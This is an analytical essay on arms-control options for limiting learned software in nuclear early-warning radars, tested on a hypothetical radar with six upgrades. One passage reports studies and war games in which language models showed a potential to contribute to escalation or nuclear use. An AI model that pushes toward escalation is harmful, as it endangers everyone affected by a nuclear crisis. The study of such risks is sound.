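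Each government could instead declare what its warning software does without an operator's approval, for example whether it hides tracks or sends alarms to leaders. The United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states came close to this in 1997, when they signed agreements separating the ABM systems that the treaty limited from defences against shorter-range missiles. They based the distinction partly on interceptor speed, which others could observe in tests, and planned to exchange information on their programmes every year, according to the Acronym Institute. The agreements never took effect.

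Declarations can be false, as the Soviet account of Krasnoyarsk was, and disputes over them can be impossible to settle. In 2000 Russia complained about a radar at Vardø in northern Norway, which American and Norwegian officials said was for tracking space debris. Theodore Postol, an American radar expert, told The Moscow Times that the Russian concern was valid and that the station violated the spirit of the treaty. In both disputes, critics could compare the official account with the radar's position and design. They would have much less evidence for checking a declaration about software, and a false one might go undetected until an insider revealed the truth.

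The date of a major upgrade is easier to check, at least in countries that publish budgets and contracts. Hansard (2002) records the American request to upgrade Fylingdales, including its computers, software and a new communications link. But an outsider who knew the date might still not know what had changed, as with the FORGE software. Russia and China publish less, so they could check American compliance with such a rule more easily than the United States could check theirs. Governments would also still have to agree on which upgrades are major, which they failed to do over Thule.

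The number of people on duty is not a reliable sign of how much a system depends on software. At Thule, the new radar needed 13 people per shift instead of 26, but the change came with a new type of antenna. The number also doesn't show whether anyone on the shift can stop an alarm.

Governments could also judge software by testing it, as they judged interceptors under the ABM Treaty. Inspectors could play agreed recordings of launches and false signals into a warning system and see whether it sent an alarm before an operator approved it. This would check what the system does without requiring a definition of AI. However, the test could not show whether the software was written by hand or trained on data, and the host could install a different version for the inspection. The test might also show a rival which missiles the system fails to detect, so nuclear-armed states would have a good reason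 to refuse.

The ABM negotiators also planned for technology they could not yet describe. In one of the agreed statements, they promised to discuss specific limits if either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. A rule on early warning could similarly require governments to consult before a learned model takes over a function from older software. The 1972 promise did not prevent a dispute in 1985, when the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based systems of the new kinds. The Soviet Union and most of the original American negotiators disagreed. A rule on early warning would be harder to verify, because those tests would have been visible, while a government would learn of a new model in a rival's warning computers mainly if the rival disclosed it.

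## Five ways to draw the line, tested on the cases

Governments could limit early-warning software according to how engineers built it, what it does, when it entered service, whether it keeps changing afterwards, or what other evidence its users can see. SIPRI researchers Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) want limits of at least the first two kinds. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, they called for "clear red lines for both the extent and the type of AI integration", but left it to states to draw them.

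### The five candidates

A technique line restricts learned models but not hand-written rules. The best argument for it is that people can check a written rule more easily than a learned model. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) points out that rule-based systems decide consistently, while a neural network's answers are hard to explain. Operators may then lack the time or information to challenge a mistake. Messmer does not propose banning learned models, and thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time. Her contrast makes older software seem easier to understand than it was, since Petrov's screen did not show him the reasons for its warning either.

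A function line permits any software to detect and track objects, but restricts software that characterises an attack or advises leaders. The main argument for it, from Agahi, is that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Petrov relied on such context when he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

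Several expert proposals also draw the line by function. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against using AI for automated retaliatory launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, identifies benefits in planning and predictive maintenance but recommends that people keep judgement over critical decisions. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most, then agree on technical limits for each. That would avoid much of the argument over what AI is. They also expect limits based on technical characteristics to become outdated quickly, which is a problem for drawing the line by technique.

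A date line exempts systems already in service on an agreed day and requires a review of major changes after it. States could sign without switching anything off, and reviewers could concentrate on new software. The ABM Treaty and the AI Act both contain such exemptions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* offers a model for the reviews. It recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in 2022. These reviews are broader than those a date line requires, because they recur and do not exempt old systems.

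A frozen-model line permits learned models only if they do not change after testing, so that the test results stay valid in service. It is a constructed option, though the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons contains a similar measure. The 2023 American-led declaration on military AI calls for a weaker measure, continuous monitoring and testing throughout a system's life, according to Su and colleagues.

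An evidence line, also a constructed option, applies to all software, old or new. People who assess the software's output must have access to evidence that has not passed through it. A strict version requires evidence from a different kind of sensor. A looser version accepts separately processed data from the same sensor, such as the images that Petrov's visual operators watched. The American practice of confirming an attack with both satellites and radar is close to the strict version.

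### One radar, six upgrades

Suppose a coastal radar has run on hand-written software since the 1970s. The software detects objects, tracks them and predicts where they will land. The crew decides which objects are missiles and how large an attack might be, and reports to a national command post that also receives satellite data. Over fifteen years, engineers make six changes:

1. They move the old code, unaltered, to a new computer.
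2. They run a program that resets the detection thresholds to the values that would have produced the fewest errors on ten years of recordings.
3. They add a learned filter that removes tracks it classifies as false before the crew sees them.
4. They add a learned classifier that labels each remaining track as a missile, satellite, aircraft or piece of debris.
5. They add a learned model that combines all the tracks into one score, such as "attack confidence 94%".
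6. They add a language model, which generates text, to draft the assessment that officers send to national leaders.

The table assumes that every learned part is frozen.

| Upgrade | Technique | Function | Date | Frozen models | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New computer | Allowed | Allowed | Exempt | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Tuned thresholds | Restricted | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |
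| 3. Track filter | Restricted | Disputed | Review, if "major" | Allowed | Allowed only if the crew can see removed tracks |
| 4. Missile classifier | Restricted | Disputed | Review | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can see the track behind each label |
| 5. Confidence score | Restricted | Restricted | Review | Allowed | Allowed if officers can see the tracks and the satellite data |
| 6. Drafted assessment | Restricted | Restricted | Review | Allowed | Allowed if officers have time to check the draft against its sources |

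All five lines permit the new computer, but that does not make it safe. A faulty chip could corrupt its messages, as one did at NORAD in 1980. Only the evidence line would then help, because officers at the command post could compare the radar's report with the satellite data.

The technique line seems too strict about the tuned thresholds, which are a few numbers that any engineer can read, but automatic tuning can go wrong in a way that hand-setting probably would not. Suppose the recordings contain five real launches, and the old thresholds detected all five but also produced 1,000 false detections. Higher thresholds would produce only 100 false detections but miss two of the launches. A program that counted every error equally would choose the higher thresholds, because they reduce the total from 1,000 errors to 102. An engineer would notice that the radar now missed 40% of launches if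 somebody asked her to look, but the function line and the frozen-model line would not require anyone to ask her.

The function line does not settle how to treat the classifier, because classification comes after tracking and before attack characterisation. Negotiators would have to decide where it belongs. Oko's false alarm began with a wrong classification, which is a good reason to restrict classification. But American software was already matching infrared signatures automatically in 1980, so a restriction would also affect systems that states have relied on for decades.

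The technique line is too lenient about confidence scores because it restricts only learned ones. It would permit a hand-written score, even one that rated a reflection of the Sun as an attack of "highest" reliability. The function line covers both kinds of score.

The frozen-model line works worst for the language model. The model's parameters may be fixed, but its draft also depends on the instructions and documents it receives, which engineers can change without retraining it. Many such programs also choose words partly at random, so the same tracks could produce a cautious draft on one run and an alarming one on another. Testing the frozen model would therefore reveal less about how it behaves in service than testing a frozen classifier would.

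A draft determines which doubts reach a leader, though drafting can look like clerical work. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that the main international efforts on military AI do not adequately address decision-support software. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, cites several studies and war games in which language models showed a potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. This is only indirect evidence about the drafted assessment, because summarising radar tracks is a much narrower task than advising on a crisis.

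### Why the filter is the hardest case

An engineer may see the filter as routine processing, because it produces no alarm or attack assessment and radar software has always discarded weak echoes. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction also includes distinguishing missiles from known satellites in its definition of detection. A government could use that definition to argue that the function line permits the filter.

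But the crew has little chance to correct the filter's mistakes, because when the filter removes a real track, they have no sign that anything is missing. By contrast, if the classifier labels a missile as a satellite, the track stays on the screen, and an experienced operator may see that no satellite follows such a path. If the confidence score is too high, officers can ask what the satellites have detected.

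The filter is still probably not the most dangerous of the six upgrades. A missing track would mostly delay the warning, since the satellites or another radar would probably detect the attack, whereas a false alarm could lead to a nuclear war by mistake. The confidence score and the drafted assessment add more to that risk because they could make a false alarm more convincing, while a good filter would prevent some false alarms. The filter might contribute to accidental war mainly through its effect on crews. If they rarely see a false track, they may become too ready to believe the tracks that remain, a form of what Su and colleagues call automation bias.

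So there are two separate reasons to restrict software. It may hide something real, or it may make something false look real. The function line was designed for the second danger, which is why it handles the filter so badly.

A rule that whatever a crew could see before an upgrade must remain available afterwards is more workable than a ban on software hiding anything. Such a ban would outlaw every warning radar, since a detection threshold hides all the echoes below it. Under the more workable rule, engineers could install the filter if it moved doubtful tracks to a second screen, or if the crew could recall them and regularly checked a sample. The rule would also settle the dispute over the tuned thresholds, because the crew would keep access to any detections that the new thresholds removed, but it would not recover anything the original thresholds already hid.

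### Combining the lines

A rule could combine the technique and function lines by restricting learned models only when they characterise attacks or advise leaders. This is close to SIPRI's idea of limiting both the type and the extent of AI. The rule would permit the tuned thresholds but restrict the learned score and the drafted assessment. However, the filter would remain in dispute, and a hand-written confidence score would still be legal.

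A line based on function alone would restrict software now in use, because warning systems already characterise attacks automatically, as BMEWS did when it supplied a rough count of warheads. Adding a cutoff date would let states keep that software and review later changes to it, whether people or a training procedure set the new values.

The result would depend on what counts as a major change. Suppose a treaty requires a review only if an upgrade makes the radar miss more than 1% of the missiles it reported before. The filter removes 0.4% of missile tracks, the classifier mislabels 0.5% of those that remain, and the confidence score is too low to prompt a report for 0.6% of the rest. No single upgrade requires a review, but together they lose:

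1 − (0.996 × 0.995 × 0.994) ≈ 0.015, or about 1.5%

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that compounding failures could be catastrophic, even though some small effects of AI may differ little from those of older technology. It adds that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so testing each part separately is not enough. Negotiators could at least keep small changes from adding up unnoticed by comparing every new version with the system in service on the agreed date, rather than with the previous version.

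Requiring both frozen models and independent evidence is the most permissive combination. It would allow all six upgrades if people could check each output by another route. Freezing the models would make those checks more useful, because a crew can learn how a model tends to behave if it stays the same. But the combination depends heavily on officers having time to check, and the drafted assessment is likely to arrive when they have the least time.

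The date and evidence lines work better together. The date line determines when a review takes place, and the evidence line gives the reviewers something specific to check. They would check whether the crew can recover tracks the filter removed, and whether officers can see the tracks and satellite data behind the confidence score. Such a review before June 1980 could have found that NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, though it probably would not have found the faulty chip.

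This pairing still exempts software already in use that hides or misclassifies objects, unless the duty to provide evidence applies to existing systems from the start. Adding a display or a direct data feed to an old system costs money, but the state can keep the system running during the work.

### What governments could accept

A precise rule is useless if the states that own warning systems refuse it, or if they can sign it and change nothing.

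| Line | Can a state keep its present system? | Which states it favours | Easiest way around it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Yes, if it is hand-written | Those with mature hand-written software | Type trained values into a specification | Very little without development records |
| Function | Only if existing attack estimates are exempt | No obvious group | Call a confidence score "track quality" | What the system does in a staged test |
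| Date | Yes | Those with complete systems | Call an upgrade maintenance | Dates of large contracts, in open countries |
| Frozen models | Probably | Those that can retest often | Install a retrained version every night | Very little without version records |
| Independent evidence | Yes in the looser version | Those with several kinds of sensor | Provide data that nobody has time to read | Whether the sensors exist, not who sees their data |

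The strict version of the evidence line could be unacceptable even to the United States. On Blair's timeline, radars detect intercontinental missiles no earlier than minute ten. A rule prohibiting any notification before radar confirmation would leave the President at most about seven minutes before the decision at minute seventeen. A better rule would let officers send the first warning but require them to mark it as unconfirmed.

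India and Pakistan have even less time. During their conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether one of the missiles carried a nuclear warhead. Officers could hardly consult a second source of evidence in that time. Pakistan would also have a strong incentive to automate its assessment, and any rule that slowed it could look like a threat to the country's security.

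A cut-off date would be unequal for a different reason. Su and colleagues describe China as building a layered network of early-warning radars and satellites, and report that India has negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars. A cut-off in 2027 might exempt most of the American and Russian systems but require a review of a radar that India received in 2028. There is a safety argument for reviewing new systems, since they have no service record, but India might still see the rule as one more privilege for the countries that got nuclear weapons first. Negotiators could exempt systems already under construction, but states would then have a reason to declare everything they might want to build.

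Under a date line, any learned software in service when a treaty takes effect would become "existing automation", so delay would make the exemption larger. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. Three months later, two American defence analysts wrote in War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon. Both accounts may be right, because STRATCOM can use AI to analyse data without giving it a central part in missile warning.

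States could relabel their systems to evade any of these lines, or to escape the rule's scope altogether. Su and colleagues suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover all platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise describe their systems as conventional. They could do the same with satellites that warn of both nuclear and conventional missiles. Defining the scope as "NC3" is no safer, because the rule could then cover an American warning satellite but not a Chinese one. The American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control.

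Outsiders could verify very little under any of the lines. Su and colleagues write that AI does not necessarily change a weapon system's physical signature, and that the access needed for verification is practically impossible to get even when states cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that countries may have no means of verifying one another's human control. The evidence line is slightly easier to verify because a rival can see that a state has both radars and satellites, but not whether their data reach separate screens.

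Most proposals therefore rely on states to check themselves. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* would require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Auditors with security clearances could read development records and test the filter on old recordings. These audits could make each country's system safer, but rival governments would have little reason to trust it because they would see only what the state chose to publish.

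### If people decide on launch anyway

Some would argue that none of these lines is necessary, because people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983 people recognised false alarms before anyone launched. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives this view some support, because it expects no government to hand the launch decision to a machine. India also limited its promise to that decision when it told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

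The past alarms support this view less than they seem to. Officers rejected them mostly because they had information that the faulty output did not affect. In 1960 the alarm came without predicted impact points, and in 1980 the displays fed directly by the sensors stayed empty. Several of the six upgrades could remove such information. If the command post received only a confidence score of 94% and a fluent assessment based on it, officers could agree with the software or distrust it, but they would have little to check it against. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly questions what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also argues that human launch authority will mean something only if agreements turn the general principle into operational safeguards.

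Even the article in AI Frontiers warns that AI could lead people into war through miscalculation, arms racing and the speed of machines.

A more practical objection is that restrictions could block useful software. Messmer and the Federation of American Scientists both think AI could process warning data faster and so give leaders more time. This is a reason to avoid a general ban on learned models in early warning. The objection doesn't apply to a requirement that crews be able to recover the tracks a filter removes, because the filter would keep running.

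### If an exemption protects dangerous old software

The opposite objection is that any exemption for existing systems protects the only kind of warning software known to have produced nuclear false alarms. Much of this is true. A technique line would have permitted Thule's radar and, if its rules were hand-written, Oko. A date line could also have exempted each system when it was least reliable. Thule's Moon alarm came five days after the station began operating, and Oko's 1983 alarm came about a year after it formally entered combat service. Su and colleagues cite the 1983 alarm as an example of the danger of immature or insufficiently tested systems. Under a date line, being in service counts as a sign of safety, even for a system that has been running for less than a week.

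Negotiators could require a minimum period of service before a system qualified for an exemption. A five-year minimum would have excluded Thule in 1960 and Oko in 1983. It would not have excluded NORAD's warning system in 1980 if negotiators counted the age of the whole system. The fault there was a single chip, which can fail in equipment of any age.

An exemption can also cover only some requirements. Phalanx is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review but still has to undergo testing and legal review. A state could likewise keep its old tracker without an initial review but still have to give officers independent evidence, test the system on separate equipment and report its false alarms.

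Other remedies make a false alarm less dangerous whether it was caused by the Moon, a faulty chip or a learned confidence score. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which Nobel laureates and other experts issued in July, urges states to extend decision time and move away from launch-on-warning, which means firing before an incoming attack lands. A leader who does not have to decide by minute seventeen can wait for radar data, and then for the predicted time of impact.

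Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the same declaration calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations. That treaty would need one or more of the five lines to define "reckless", and it might not cover hand-written software. The appeal for more decision time needs no definition of AI, but meeting it would require governments to change how they plan to fight a nuclear war. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly. A government that refuses to give up the option of launching quickly might still agree to install a second display.
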